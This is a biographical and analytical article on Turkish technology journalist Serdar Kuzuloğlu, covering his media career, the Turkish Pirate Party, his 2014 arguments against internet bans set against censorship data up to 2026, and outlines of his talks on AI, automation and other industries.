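# Serdar Kuzuloğlu: a career in Turkish technology journalism and public speaking

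## Newspapers, radio and news websites, 1995 to 2008

M. Serdar Kuzuloğlu is a Turkish journalist and public speaker who has covered the internet since the mid-1990s. He started in newspapers, moved into radio and television, and built websites for a large media group's newspapers. In 2008 he founded a company that ran its own websites. Later he wrote a column for the daily Radikal and presented Sosyal Medya ("social media") on TRT, the public broadcaster. In its 2014 interview *A war against the Internet ‘is one the state cannot win’*, Hürriyet Daily News called him one of the pioneers of Turkish newspapers' move online.

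Most of the dates for these years come from *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu*, an undated profile by Speaker Agency, which offers him as a speaker. Its biography describes the Radikal column as current, so that text must predate Radikal's closure in March 2016. Hürriyet Daily News printed a shorter career summary beside its interview. The two match so closely, down to the order of the details, that both probably draw on the same CV, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

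### The Doğan group and the first Turkish news sites

Kuzuloğlu spent much of his career at companies owned by Aydın Doğan, the founder of Doğan Holding. Doğan set up his first industrial company in 1974 and became a publisher in 1979, when he bought the daily Milliyet. He bought Hürriyet in 1994, according to Media Ownership Monitor, a database of news outlet ownership. The group also started its own papers, including Radikal, a liberal daily first published on 13 October 1996.

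The internet in Turkey was only slightly older than these new papers. NTVMSNBC (2005), a Turkish news site, dates the country's first connection to 12 April 1993, when a leased line linked Middle East Technical University in Ankara with Washington. That university and Bilkent University put up the first Turkish websites the same year. For a long time, all of the country's international internet traffic went through two lines of 64 kilobits per second. A one-megabyte file takes about two minutes to transfer over one such line with no other traffic. Companies and institutions could get accounts from 1994, when the first commercial provider, tr.net, opened.

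The Turkish magazine Aktüel put its content online in July 1995, and the newspaper Zaman began publishing some of its news and columns online that December. Milliyet became the first Turkish newspaper to put its entire contents online, in late November 1996. Hürriyet and Sabah did the same on 1 January 1997, Radikal on 28 March 1998 and Cumhuriyet in May 1998.

Kuzuloğlu told Hürriyet Daily News that Turks got to know the web at the same time as everyone else, and that Turkey began building high-speed broadband when South Korea did but was less successful at bringing it into homes. He credits newspapers with making the internet popular in the mid-1990s, partly because they gave Turks living abroad a way to read news from home.

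### Posta, Radikal and Sanal Alem

Kuzuloğlu started in journalism in 1995 on the team that founded the daily Posta. He worked on the editorial side and edited the paper's science and technology page until 1996. The short biography in International Podcast Day's *Zihnimin Kivrimlari Podcast* gives the same starting year but no employer.

Kuzuloğlu next worked at Radikal. Speaker Agency and Hürriyet Daily News both place him in its founding team, as technology editor, in 1997, but the paper had been on sale since October 1996. He may have joined in its first months, with "founding team" used loosely for the early staff, or the year may be slightly off.

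At Radikal he took charge of Sanal Alem ("virtual world"), a page devoted entirely to the internet. Posta's page had also covered the rest of science and technology. In 1998 Sanal Alem became a separate supplement to the newspaper. Radikal opened its own website in March of that year.

Neither career summary describes what Sanal Alem printed, how often it came out or when it ended. Radikal sold few copies, about 25,000 a day in July 2013, but was known for its columnists and its coverage of culture and intellectual debate. As a Radikal supplement, Sanal Alem probably reached a small, educated readership, the group most likely to be online in the late 1990s. Radikal's online archive disappeared when its website went offline in July 2022.

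Kuzuloğlu also wrote for the computer magazines .net, PC Magazine, PC Life, Computerworld and PC World. Speaker Agency lists these titles but gives no dates or articles. In December 1997 Milliyet (1997) reported a survey of Turkish internet users by a company called MagNet, in which PC World had the most visited Turkish site, with a 12% share. The site offered software support and links for everyone from amateurs to professionals. Milliyet's own site led the newspapers with 9%, ahead of Hürriyet with 7%, Sabah with 3% and the sports daily Fanatik with 1%. The figures deserve some caution because Milliyet was reporting its own lead over other newspapers, but it had no reason to invent a computer magazine's lead over all of them. PC World's lead suggests that many Turkish internet users in 1997 were online because they were interested in computers.

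### Building the newspapers' websites

According to Speaker Agency, Kuzuloğlu also set up and directed the websites of Fanatik, Radikal and the financial daily Finansal Forum. The agency gives no years, but Fanatik had a site by the time of the MagNet survey in December 1997, and Radikal's opened in March 1998. If he built the first version of each, he did so while editing Sanal Alem.

Radikal stopped printing on 21 June 2014 and continued only online until it closed in 2016.

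By his own account, Kuzuloğlu also worked at Milliyet at some point after its website opened. Asked in 2014 how the internet had developed in Turkey, he named the online publication of university exam results as a key stage and recalled that Milliyet's website, "where I worked at the time", collapsed when it provided them. Speaker Agency's list of his employers and the career summary in Hürriyet Daily News both omit Milliyet. His job there and the year of the crash are unknown. A web job would fit with his work on other sites of the Doğan group, which owned Milliyet, but that is a guess.

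The story helps explain how the internet spread beyond enthusiasts. Readers could buy a newspaper at any kiosk and had no pressing need to see it on a screen, but exam candidates and their families all wanted results at the same moment, and a website could give each of them an individual answer at once. This demand also strained servers, because a machine that could handle a newspaper's ordinary readership had to answer a large part of a school year within hours. The only evidence for this particular crash is Kuzuloğlu's memory of it, which he recounted many years later. Milliyet's site did not suffer for long, and in 2008 the traffic-ranking service Alexa still placed it first among Turkish newspaper sites.

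### Radyo Kozmos and the first Turkish podcast

Speaker Agency gives no dates for Kuzuloğlu's career between 1998 and 2002. In 2002 he was presenting a radio programme, Radyo Kozmos, on a station the agency calls Radio 92.3, and he was still presenting it in 2004. The agency claims that in 2005 the programme became the first Turkish podcast and that the Informatics Association of Turkey, a professional body for computing, named it the best technology radio programme.

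A podcast is a series of audio files that a listener's software downloads from a feed as new episodes appear. A radio presenter already has the recordings, so turning a broadcast into a podcast mostly means putting them online and publishing a feed. Listeners then don't have to be within range of the transmitter or tune in at a set hour.

A source outside the agency, Özcan's *The Podcast Ecosystem in Türkiye*, supports the podcast claim. Özcan writes that the word "podcasting" caught on among American creators in September 2004 and first appeared in Turkish media a month later, in Kuzuloğlu's blog post "Trend: Podcasting". Özcan also writes that Kuzuloğlu released his radio programme as a podcast in 2005, the first in the country. Özcan does not name the programme, but the year and format match Radyo Kozmos.

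Rıfat Özcan knows the field, having founded a podcast app and taught podcasting at a university, but he was writing some twenty years later and cites no evidence that Kuzuloğlu's podcast was the first. He may have heard the story from Kuzuloğlu. The claim is still plausible, because if the blog post did introduce the word to Turkey in October 2004, anyone else had little more than a year to make a podcast before Kuzuloğlu did. "The first known Turkish podcast" is therefore a fair description.

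Kuzuloğlu was the first to release a podcast, about fifteen years before podcasting boomed in Turkey, but it did not attract a large following. Özcan reports that later Turkish podcasts struggled for years and that growth began only shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 downloads per device rose 5.2-fold, the fastest audience growth in the world according to the analytics service Chartable, and the number of Turkish-language podcasts grew 3.5-fold. By 2025 there were more than 20,000.

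Speaker Agency is the only source for the award. Judging by its title, the association was honouring a radio programme, so the award is not evidence that Radyo Kozmos was the first podcast.

### Television, Doğan TV Holding and MYK Medya

Kuzuloğlu moved into television while Radyo Kozmos was still running. In 2004 he prepared and presented Technosohbet ("techno-chat") on a station that Speaker Agency calls Technology Channel, and in 2007 he presented Bilişime Yön Verenler (roughly "those who steer computing") on Business Channel. The second title suggests interviews with leading people in the industry, but the agency does not describe either programme's contents or say how long it ran.

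In 2007 he also became director of new generation services at Doğan TV Holding, the Doğan group's broadcasting company. This was his most senior post in the group. The job covered the television channels Kanal D and Star, the pay-television platform D-Smart, the radio stations Radyo D and Radyo Moda, and the company's other channels. Speaker Agency describes the work as digitising content and improving interactive services. His role was broader than in the 1990s, when he had set up sites for individual newspapers. The agency does not say when he left, and his impact is hard to judge because it gives no figures and names no service that he launched.

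In 2008 he founded MYK Medya, which Speaker Agency describes as a content agency. It brought together websites including Yahoyt.com, Televidyon.com, AlkislarlaYasiyorum.com and Kaybolduk.biz. The names are playful. Alkışlarla Yaşıyorum means "I live on applause", and Kaybolduk.biz is a pun on its domain ending, since *kaybolduk* is Turkish for "we got lost" and *biz* for "we". Speaker Agency ranks the four sites among the most popular in their field, but does not name the field, give visitor numbers or say what became of the company.

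## The Pirate Party and the case against internet bans, 2009 to 2014

### The 2007 internet law

Kuzuloğlu founded MYK Medya in 2008, soon after Turkey's new law on internet content, Law No. 5651, took effect in November 2007. The law let courts order internet providers to block access to a website or page. The Telecommunications Communication Presidency (TİB), a government agency, could issue the same orders without asking a court first. OpenNet Initiative's *At Least 6000 Websites Censored From Turkey* (2009) named YouTube, DailyMotion, WordPress and Google Groups among the foreign services that Turkey had blocked under the law by September of that year.

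Administrative orders soon outnumbered court orders. In 2014 the European Commission counted more than 50,000 websites blocked in Turkey, of which courts had banned only 6,000, according to the European Policy Centre's *Internet “Freedom” in Turkey*.

The simplest way for a provider to carry out a blocking order is through the domain name system (DNS), the directory in which a computer looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The provider gives no answer, or a false one, for the banned site, so its customers' browsers cannot find it. Users can get around this in a minute or two by switching to another company's directory. Providers can also block the numerical address itself. Users usually get around that with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to a computer abroad that fetches the banned pages.

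Neither method works well for blocking a single page. On an encrypted connection, the provider can generally see which site a user is visiting but not which page, so it has to block the whole site or leave the page accessible. The alternative is to get the site's owner to remove the page or hide it from visitors in Turkey.

### The Pirate Party movement

According to Speaker Agency, Kuzuloğlu launched the Pirate Party movement in Turkey on 26 August 2009. The agency mentions nobody else, but Wikipedia names İsmail Hakkı Polat as a co-founder. The agency sells Kuzuloğlu's talks and has little reason to credit others, so its omission of Polat is only weak evidence against Wikipedia's account.

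The model was the Swedish Pirate Party, which Rick Falkvinge founded in 2006 in response to strict copyright law and growing anti-terrorist surveillance. The music and film industries had used "pirate" for people who shared copyrighted files, and the party adopted the word. As Konak (2024) explains in *İsveç Korsan Partisi ve Korsan Siyaseti*, it began with the single issue of digital copyright and wanted to legalise non-commercial sharing. Enforcing copyright online means finding out who downloads what, so the party soon took up privacy and anonymity too.

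According to Kavoğlu in *Teknolojik Değişimin Siyasal Alana Yansımaları*, Sweden required 500 signatures to register a party, and the Pirate Party collected 4,725 in 36 hours. It won 0.63% of the vote in the 2006 national election. In the European Parliament election of June 2009 it won 7.13%, enough for seats, and more imitators appeared. Farivar (2009) described the trend in *Pirate Parties spring up around the world* on 30 June, eight weeks before the Turkish launch.

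The Turkish movement's name suggests that it shared the Swedish Pirate Party's aims of looser copyright, privacy and free access to information, but Speaker Agency does not describe its programme. Copyright and access soon became a single issue in Turkey, where users found in September 2009 that MySpace had been blocked over copyright. A public prosecutor in Istanbul's Beyoğlu district had issued the order on 26 June. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, objected that only a judge may order a block, according to bianet's *Copyright protection shouldn't undermine freedom of speech*.

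The movement probably never reached many people. In April 2010 Kavoğlu surveyed 100 accounting students at a vocational school in Lüleburgaz, in north-western Turkey, about the Swedish party's ideas. The students were broadly favourable, but even most of those who liked the ideas said they would not vote for such a party in Turkey. Kavoğlu warns against generalising from such a small group. Still, in the study he treated a Turkish pirate party as hypothetical, about eight months after Kuzuloğlu launched the movement. The movement still had a spokesperson after the summer of 2013. Later, a newer group applied to join the international federation of pirate parties. Its application, *Membership Application of New PPTR*, described the old movement as inactive and the new party as not yet registered.

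### The Radikal column and Sosyal Medya

By 2014 Kuzuloğlu was a columnist at Radikal, where he had once edited Sanal Alem. Hürriyet Daily News says the column covered technology, while Speaker Agency describes it as a weekly column on world trends. Neither gives its start or end date, but it must have ended by March 2016, when Radikal closed.

The dates of Sosyal Medya, his TRT programme, are even less certain. Speaker Agency calls it Turkey's longest-running programme about social media but gives no start date, so nobody can check the claim against rival programmes. The agency's biography lists the programme and his Radikal column as current work, so Sosyal Medya was on air at some point before Radikal closed. The career summary in Hürriyet Daily News does not mention the programme.

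### The 2014 interview

Kuzuloğlu's interview with Hürriyet Daily News dates from early 2014, almost certainly before 21 March. He refers to the Gezi Park protests of 2013 as "last summer", and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who became president in August 2014, is still prime minister. Nobody mentions that the government blocked Twitter on 21 March, which would have been the obvious topic.

A corruption investigation became public on 17 December 2013 and cost four ministers their posts. Social media users shared what they said were case documents and wiretapped phone calls, including some of Erdoğan's, according to Global Issues' *Internet Holds a Presidential Hope* (2014). Erdoğan called the investigation a conspiracy to bring down his government. Parliament then amended the internet law, and President Abdullah Gül approved the changes on 18 February. EDRi's *The Turkish Government is trying to justify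 Internet censorship* criticised the changes for giving the telecommunications authority too much discretion with too few legal safeguards.

Kuzuloğlu said he could understand why a state would not want to leave the internet alone, but he objected that the government was promising what it could not deliver. Erdoğan had said that Turkey could close Facebook if necessary. Kuzuloğlu thought the threat was meaningless in practice and would lead people to question the state's authority. He argued that officials should work out how to avoid the conduct that the recordings exposed, rather than how to block the sites that hosted them.

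He was wrong about the threat. Within weeks the government blocked all of Twitter because the company had not complied with requests to ban anonymous users who linked to the alleged leaks. His larger claim, that a state cannot win a war against the internet, rests on several arguments, some of which have held up better than others.

### Borders and platforms

Kuzuloğlu argued that the internet does not fit within one state's jurisdiction. When a Turk living in Australia addresses Turks in Turkey, it is unclear which country's rules apply. His argument leaves out the company that carries the message. The European Policy Centre noted that in the first half of 2014 Facebook blocked 1,893 pieces of content at Turkey's request, compared with 34 at Germany's.

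Such cooperation has since become central to how Turkey controls social media. In September 2026 Turkish authorities ordered blocks on at least 1,270 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and the company hid 90% of them from users in Turkey, according to *Sansür Dalgası Eylül’de Tsunamiye Dönüştü* (2026) by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD). İFÖD, a Turkish group that tracks blocking, had follower figures for 1,227 of the accounts. They had more than 35 million followers in total, though people who follow several of them are counted more than once. Changing a DNS setting does not reveal an account that X itself is hiding, but a VPN may if X treats the user as being abroad.

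Twenty-one human rights and press freedom groups asked the authorities in October 2026 to stop issuing blocking orders, and asked the platforms to refuse demands that violate freedom of expression (Anka Haber, *Hak ve basın örgütlerinden Türkiye'ye internet özgürlüğü çağrısı*, 2026). The appeal to the platforms makes sense because the state can put pressure on them. Turkey can slow a platform's traffic or fine it, and a company that wants Turkish users and advertising has reasons to give in.

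### YouTube and the back door

Kuzuloğlu's best evidence was YouTube. Turkey blocked it from May 2008 to October 2010, and he said, citing official statistics he did not name, that it had remained among the country's five most visited sites throughout. The claim is plausible because a DNS block is easy to avoid, but a ranking only compares a site with others, so YouTube could have lost much of its audience and stayed in the top five.

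People kept evading blocks, as Kuzuloğlu had predicted. When the government blocked Twitter in March 2014, soon after the interview, many users already knew from the YouTube ban how to change their DNS settings, and a hashtag about the block trended worldwide. It is much harder to establish how many people gave up instead.

The longer a block lasts, the more that second group matters. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 and restored access in January 2020, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the ban. Anyone with a VPN could still read it during the block, but most people reach an encyclopedia by searching for the answer to a passing question, and they have little reason to turn on a VPN when the next result opens normally. The gaming platform Roblox, which has many young users, was blocked for nearly two years, until June 2026.

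Kuzuloğlu also gave a historical reason why bans must fail. He said the internet was invented so that the United States could still be run after a Russian nuclear strike on the Pentagon, and that it therefore always has a back door, a plan B and a plan C. This popular story merges two projects. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed a communications network meant to survive a nuclear attack. ARPANET, which grew into the internet, began operating in 1969 so that researchers at different sites could share scarce computers. Its builders used a technique Baran had helped develop, which splits messages into packets that can take different routes.

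The technique helps a network work around damage, but it does not help users whose government orders every provider to disconnect them, because no other route remains. Iran did this in February 2026, and its nationwide shutdown lasted about 88 days, according to bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026). Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that it was the longest shutdown the US democracy watchdog Freedom House has recorded in its annual internet survey. They also report that Russia has tightened its control over providers. The high cost of a shutdown like Iran's to the state that imposes it protects users better than anything in the network's design.

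### What counts as winning

"There is no state that has won this struggle," Kuzuloğlu told the newspaper. He said that China had 40,000 civil servants working on censorship and that even they admitted they were not succeeding, but he gave no source for the number or the admission. It is true that no state has won if winning means that no citizen ever sees a banned page, but a government may be satisfied if most people never come across the material or are afraid to post it.

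Freedom House scores countries from 0 to 100 for internet freedom. In 2026, China, Iran and Myanmar each received 9. Estonia, which Kuzuloğlu had praised for treating internet access as a constitutional right, scored highest, with 91. Turkey received 31, the lowest score in Europe and the same as the year before.

The breakdown of Turkey's score in Freedom House's *Turkey* (2026) bears directly on his argument:

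| Category | Points | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to access | 14 | 25 | 56% |
| Limits on content | 10 | 35 | 29% |
| Violations of user rights | 7 | 40 | 18% |

Turkey does best on internet access and worst on what may happen to people for what they do online. Kuzuloğlu was mostly talking about access. Freedom House reports that journalists, activists and ordinary users faced criminal charges for what they posted, and that the authorities slowed social media during opposition demonstrations. A "disinformation" law of late 2022 added prison sentences for spreading false information, according to Medya News' *Internet freedom in Turkey categorised as not free*. A VPN lets people read banned pages but doesn't protect those who post under their own names from prosecution.

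Fear of prosecution can lead people to censor themselves, which is difficult to measure because nobody can count the posts people decide not to write. Anonymity offers some protection, but the government is now moving to restrict it. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocked 232,000 websites in 2025 as digital censorship expanded* describes a legal change scheduled for November 2026 that would require social media users to verify their identities through the state's online services portal. Critics expect it to have a "massive chilling effect" on political speech.

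Kuzuloğlu also said in 2014 that the tools were in the people's hands for the first time. The state has since started using the same tools. *Is the internet helping democracy or autocracy in Turkey?* recounts that Erdoğan, who had compared social media to a knife in a murderer's hand, sent his first tweet on 8 February 2015. Freedom House reports that networks of online trolls spread pro-government disinformation.

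Turkey had blocked at least 6,000 sites by September 2009 and more than 50,000 by 2014, and it blocked 232,000 in 2025 alone. These counts don't show whether the bans work. The operator of a banned site can reopen it at a new address, which the authorities then have to block too, so the rise may partly reflect the evasion that Kuzuloğlu described.

The figures for social media accounts are harder to explain away. bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026) reports that İFÖD counted at least 4,947 accounts under blocking orders from September to November 2026, 2,810 of them in November. İFÖD is a party to this dispute because X hid the accounts of its monitoring project, EngelliWeb, and of Yaman Akdeniz, one of the association's founders. But İFÖD cites individual rulings by number and date, including one that blocked the entire website of the news outlet T24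 over 118 items published in about a year.

The Constitutional Court has not stopped this. In 2023 it found that Article 8/A, which was added to the 2007 law later and covers grounds such as national security, did not protect people against arbitrary interference. It again found that a provision of the law lacked adequate safeguards in a unanimous ruling dated 24 September 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Constitutional Court again finds internet law lacks safeguards against arbitrary censorship* (2026). İFÖD could trace only 115 of the 1,270 accounts blocked in September to a specific decision, which makes the other orders very hard to challenge.

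### The cost to business

Kuzuloğlu's last argument was that high taxes, weak incentives and constantly changing laws already made life difficult for internet companies in Turkey, and that the risk of censorship, with penalties imposed without a court, made it worse. Friends of his were moving their internet businesses abroad. The European Policy Centre also warned in 2014 that further restrictions would harm entrepreneurship and competitiveness.

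This argument applies even though users can get around a block in minutes, because a blocked company will still lose many customers, and investors have to allow for that possibility. Kuzuloğlu was an investor and entrepreneur in digital projects, so he knew the business but also had an interest in lighter rules. He cited his friends' decisions but gave no figures, and he also blamed taxes and incentives, so his account does not show how many companies left because of censorship. His claim that "nothing flourishes" was an exaggeration even then, because in the same interview he described an explosion in mobile internet use.

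## Public speaking, artificial intelligence and current work, to 2026

### Teaching and consulting

Kuzuloğlu told Hürriyet Daily News in 2014 that commerce was part of what made the internet worth fighting for. He doubted that social media would have become so popular without a business as large as Facebook behind it. The newspaper described him at the time as an adviser to several institutions and a frequent conference speaker. Speaker Agency adds that he advised companies on digital strategy, but neither source names a client.

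In 2014 he was also teaching two graduate classes at Istanbul's Bilgi University, one on communication and marketing in social media and the other on "the new consumer and its changing behavior". Speaker Agency says that he co-founded the New Media Certificate Program at Kadir Has University, another private university in Istanbul, and taught at many others, but it does not mention Bilgi. The agency gives no start date, but the programme appears in the old biography, so it must have begun by March 2016.

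His talk "New World, New Consumer, New Company" closely resembles the second Bilgi class. It starts with who the new consumers are, what they want and dislike, and how to reach them. It then turns to companies, many of which have yet to adapt their processes to customers who expect service 24 hours a day. Traditional advertising is losing reach, and standing out in new media gets harder every day. He may have developed one from the other, and much of the material would suit both.

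Kuzuloğlu had already told Hürriyet Daily News that half of Turkey's internet users were between 15 and 35, but that use was also rising sharply among people over 55. In his talk on retail, he takes up the same point and asks whether consumers are really as far from digital life as people assume.

### Eleven talks

Speaker Agency lists eleven talks by Kuzuloğlu. Seven cover one industry or market each: retail, cars, health, finance, smart homes, food and tourism. The other four are about consumers, cybersecurity, automation and artificial intelligence. The agency has updated the list more recently than the biography on the same page, as the outline of the automation talk refers to the coronavirus pandemic of 2020.

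Several talks begin with history. The cybersecurity talk opens with the question of whether data security began with computers, and gives older examples of people protecting and losing information. It then covers ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays, which the outline ranks as the biggest threat. Under another heading, "The biggest hacker: states!", the outline describes states with huge budgets for attacking other people's computers, whose targets include confidential information about tenders. In 2014 Kuzuloğlu had described a state that was helpless against the internet. The two views are compatible, since a government that cannot keep its citizens off a website may still be able to break into a company's network.

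According to Speaker Agency, he has also spoken at TEDx, a series of local conferences that volunteers organise under a free licence from the American conference organisation TED. The agency does not say which event or in what year.

### The talk on artificial intelligence

Speaker Agency presents the AI talk as a realistic, business-focused look at a concept people hear about every day. The talk's outline traces the debate to ancient Greece. The Greeks imagined artificial servants and guards, such as Talos, the bronze giant who patrolled Crete, and the golden maidens who help the smith god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*. The term "artificial intelligence" dates only from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States.

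Fear of a being smarter than humans is nothing new either, so the outline covers what is different now. Algorithms already do many things that human intelligence cannot handle, and the outline also includes the question of what people will do for work when intelligence becomes so plentiful and cheap. Price matters because a machine that matches a skilled worker threatens few jobs while it costs more to run, but every employer has a reason to consider it once it costs less.

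Another question in the outline is whether intelligent machines will keep serving people or whether "a rebellion" is near. That choice is too narrow, because a system can do great damage without rebelling if it carries out a badly worded instruction or its owner wants the damage.

A second pair of alternatives is a "golden age of creativity" and a nightmare of "useless people". The latter phrase recalls the "useless class" in *Homo Deus*, a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari that appeared in English in 2016, though the outline does not mention him. Harari meant people who are unemployable because algorithms are better at any work they could do. Both futures could happen together. If software lets anyone make a decent illustration, more people will make pictures and fewer will earn a living from them. The talk also covers fashion and art, where this has become a practical concern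 since image generators reached the public in 2022.

Kuzuloğlu's talk then broadens to politics and morals, and he asks whether AI could redefine nationalism, social class and citizenship. The outline does not explain how. AI might do so by changing work, since wages do much to determine people's social class, and taxes on wages pay for much of what a state offers its citizens.

The moral question is whether there can be a world in which humans are no longer the reference point or the centre of decisions, and whether such a world makes sense. The first part is easier to answer, because software already chooses which posts people see and helps decide who gets a loan. The second depends on what people will accept, and legislators have begun to set limits. Turkey's 2016 data protection law lets people object to an unfavourable result that comes solely from automated analysis of their data.

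The outline's question about professions is whether AI will give today's experts "superpowers", replace them, or do something in between. The most important possibility in between is that AI can do both within one profession. If good software lets one translator do the work of four, that translator has gained a superpower, but the other three may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends largely on whether demand for translation grows as it gets cheaper.

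His talk on digital health describes a field where demand is unlikely to run out. According to Speaker Agency's outline, doctors recognise almost 15,000 diseases, and a growing population brings them more patients, but their day is still only 24 hours long. One question in the outline is whether AI could soon become an indispensable assistant to doctors and surgeons. If patients are waiting weeks for care, a hospital can use the time AI saves to treat more of them, so it has less reason to cut staff. This does not protect every medical job, because a hospital may need more surgeons but fewer people to read scans.

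The questions closest to a corporate audience's interests, such as whether it will still make sense to speak of customers, marketing and brands, come near the end. Shoppers choose a brand they trust partly because they have no time to compare every washing machine on sale. An AI assistant can compare them all. If shoppers leave the choice to it, manufacturers will have to influence the assistant's choice, perhaps with better product data or by paying the company that runs it.

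The outline also includes the question of whether the human mind can cope with communication and marketing driven by AI. This question matters most if people keep choosing for themselves instead of delegating their purchases. A company that hires Kuzuloğlu would want to know which to prepare for, and the answer probably differs by product. For example, people may gladly delegate buying printer ink but still want to choose their own clothes.

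The outline, which was written to interest buyers in the talk, does not include Kuzuloğlu's answers. It names no AI system, company or year, so it would have suited an audience in 2018 almost as well as one in 2026. It contains no dated forecast to check against later events.

### Automation and basic income

The automation talk, as Speaker Agency summarises it, argues that global capitalism had turned every part of the world into a point of supply, manufacturing or sale, and that the pandemic showed how much depended on keeping those links unbroken. The technology industry had spent years describing a new order with terms such as "Industry 4.0" and "dark factories". "Industry 4.0", coined in Germany in 2011, refers to factories whose machines exchange data and adjust production themselves. "Dark factories" need so few people that the lights can stay off. By keeping workers at home, the pandemic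 made a stronger case for such plants than the industry's slogans had.

According to the outline, Western economies once depended on low-paid workers in the East, but automation now lets them make goods more cheaply and nearer home, so past advantages can become disadvantages. The reasoning is sound within limits. If robots do most of the work, wages make up a smaller share of the cost and being near the customer matters more. That could help Turkey, which is close to European buyers, but it could also hurt Turkish factories that compete on low wages.

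Events have given this claim limited support. Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, in Germany and the United States, as a model for this kind of production. In November 2019 it announced it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. China, the main source of these cheap goods, has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year since 2021. A low-wage country can buy the same machines as a rich one, and it often has the component makers and experienced engineers nearby.

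The talk also raises the more basic question of whether people produce goods and services to create jobs or to sustain life. If the purpose is to sustain life, losing jobs to machines is a problem of distribution, because the goods still exist but people without wages need a way to buy them. This leads to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth. Speaker Agency's outline raises the possibility that this payment, combined with products and services made cheaper by automation, could produce a new way of life. The AI talk covers much the same question from the worker's side, namely whether work done only to earn money could end.

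When prices fall, the same payment buys more, so a smaller basic income would be enough to live on. But automation lowers some prices much more than others. It can make shoes and televisions cheaper, but it has less effect on rent in central Istanbul because it cannot create more land there. Rent is a large part of what a basic income would have to cover.

The cost is also easy to underestimate. Paying everyone a fifth of Turkey's average output per person would cost a fifth of its total output, before any savings on other benefits. Turkey collects roughly a quarter of its output in taxes and social security contributions, so even this modest payment would use up most of that revenue. For Turkey to afford it, automation would have to make the country much richer, and the state would have to tax the gains.

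Trials offer only partial guidance. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. The recipients reported greater wellbeing and worked slightly more than a comparison group. The result is evidence against the fear that people with a guaranteed income will stop working. But it provides little evidence about a new way of life, because the payments were small, everyone knew they would end after two years, and the recipients' neighbours and employers were living as before.

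Under the heading "Stains on the white collar", the outline also covers whether automation and AI affect only blue-collar workers. By 2026 they plainly affect white-collar workers too. AI systems write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions, while plumbing and cleaning still need people.

### Firmer claims about other industries

A few of the other outlines do take positions, some of which have aged badly. In the outline for the finance talk, Kuzuloğlu asks whether banking without branches is possible and answers "No." Taken literally, this was wrong. Nubank, a Brazilian bank with no branches, passed 100 million customers in 2024, and Turkey has had rules for licensing branchless digital banks since January 2022. He goes on to look for a "middle form", so he may have meant that customers still want to deal with a person when something goes wrong, which is easier to defend.

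The talk on food is the most enthusiastic. Its outline offers the secret of new billion-dollar companies whose plant-based products "taste exactly like meat". Beyond Meat, the best known of them on the stock market, went public in 2019 and was soon worth more than $10 billion. By the end of 2024 its shares had fallen more than 95% from their peak, partly because many customers tried the products and did not buy them again. Livestock use most of the world's farmland, but much of that is pasture. Only about a third of cropland grows feed, so the outline also overstates the case against livestock when it says that animals take up most of the world's arable land.

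The outline of the talk on cars lists Apple and Google as new "platform owners". In February 2024 Apple gave up its plan to build a car, but both companies' software runs on the dashboards of other makers' vehicles, so the description is accurate if it refers to software.

Kuzuloğlu appears more sceptical of new technology in other Speaker Agency outlines of his talks. The outline for his finance talk ends with "Blockchain and cryptocurrencies: really?", and the one for his smart-home talk describes 3D printers as a technology that never quite broke through.

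### Current work

Speaker Agency lists Kuzuloğlu as a journalist and "Tech&Trends Editor" but does not name any publication he edits. Its biography is too old to show whether he still teaches or advises companies.

His personal website is mserdark.com, a contraction of his name. He was probably still maintaining it after Twitter doubled the length of a tweet to 280 characters in November 2017, because he asked for an update to a tweet-sharing tool that did not yet support the longer limit. Kuzuloğlu, who argued that the state could not police the internet, has also used the joking job title *İnternet Ekipler Amiri*, roughly "chief of the internet squads". In Turkey, an *ekipler amiri* is a police officer in charge of patrol teams.

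He also appears to have returned to podcasting, long after Radyo Kozmos. His short biography on the International Podcast Day site accompanies a podcast called Zihnimin Kıvrımları ("the folds of my mind"), which he presumably hosts.
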